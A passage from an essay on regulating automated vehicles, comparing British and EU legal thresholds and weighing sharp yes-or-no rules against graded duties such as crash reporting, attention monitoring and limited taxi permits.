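Only the British test and the EU definition depend much on the machine itself. The EU definition mostly concerns whether a mechanism is present, while the British test sets a minimum level of performance. The others depend on how people have divided the work or what happens as a result. The same program could therefore cross one line without crossing another. If a carmaker improved a Level 2 system until it drove as safely as a careful person, but still told drivers to watch the road, it would still be Level 2.

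### Sharp thresholds or graded duties

Someone has to choose exactly where a legal threshold goes, as with any vague boundary. The main argument for a threshold is predictability. The user-in-charge has to know before she opens a message whether she may stop watching the road. If her responsibility fell gradually as the car's software improved, she would have to estimate how reliable the software was on the road she was on. With a yes-or-no rule, she knows what she has to do, and insurers and manufacturers can plan.

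The drawback is that manufacturers can avoid the rules by staying just below the line. Suppose approval as a self-driving car costs a manufacturer £5 million and a Level 2 system needs no approval. A company whose car almost passes the test can save the money by telling drivers to keep watching, even if it knows that many won't. The people in that car may then be in more danger than those in a slightly better one and have less legal protection.

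Graded duties reduce the incentive to stop just short of a line, because each line adds only some of the duties. A law might require crash reports for any car that steers itself, driver-attention monitoring at Level 2, and full approval only for cars that nobody has to supervise. NHTSA already requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. But each grade needs its own boundary and evidence about which side a car is on, so graded duties lead to more small disputes, though each one matters less.

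The damage a threshold does therefore depends on how much changes when a machine crosses it. It is uncertain whether a mapping vacuum is an AI system in EU law, but this matters little because the Act would probably impose no duties for an ordinary vacuum either way. A car user's immunity from prosecution is a much larger change. The British transition period softens it by giving the user time to prepare before becoming responsible for the driving.

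A sharp rule is most useful to people who must act on it within seconds. Regulators and companies have more time and more data, so their duties can change in smaller steps. Britain's first permits for driverless taxis will last only about 12 to 18 months, though the maximum is five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026). When California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, after the work-zone incidents that Popa and Paoletto reported, it could restrict the cars on the roads where they had failed and leave them running on city streets, without having to decide whether they could drive themselves in general.
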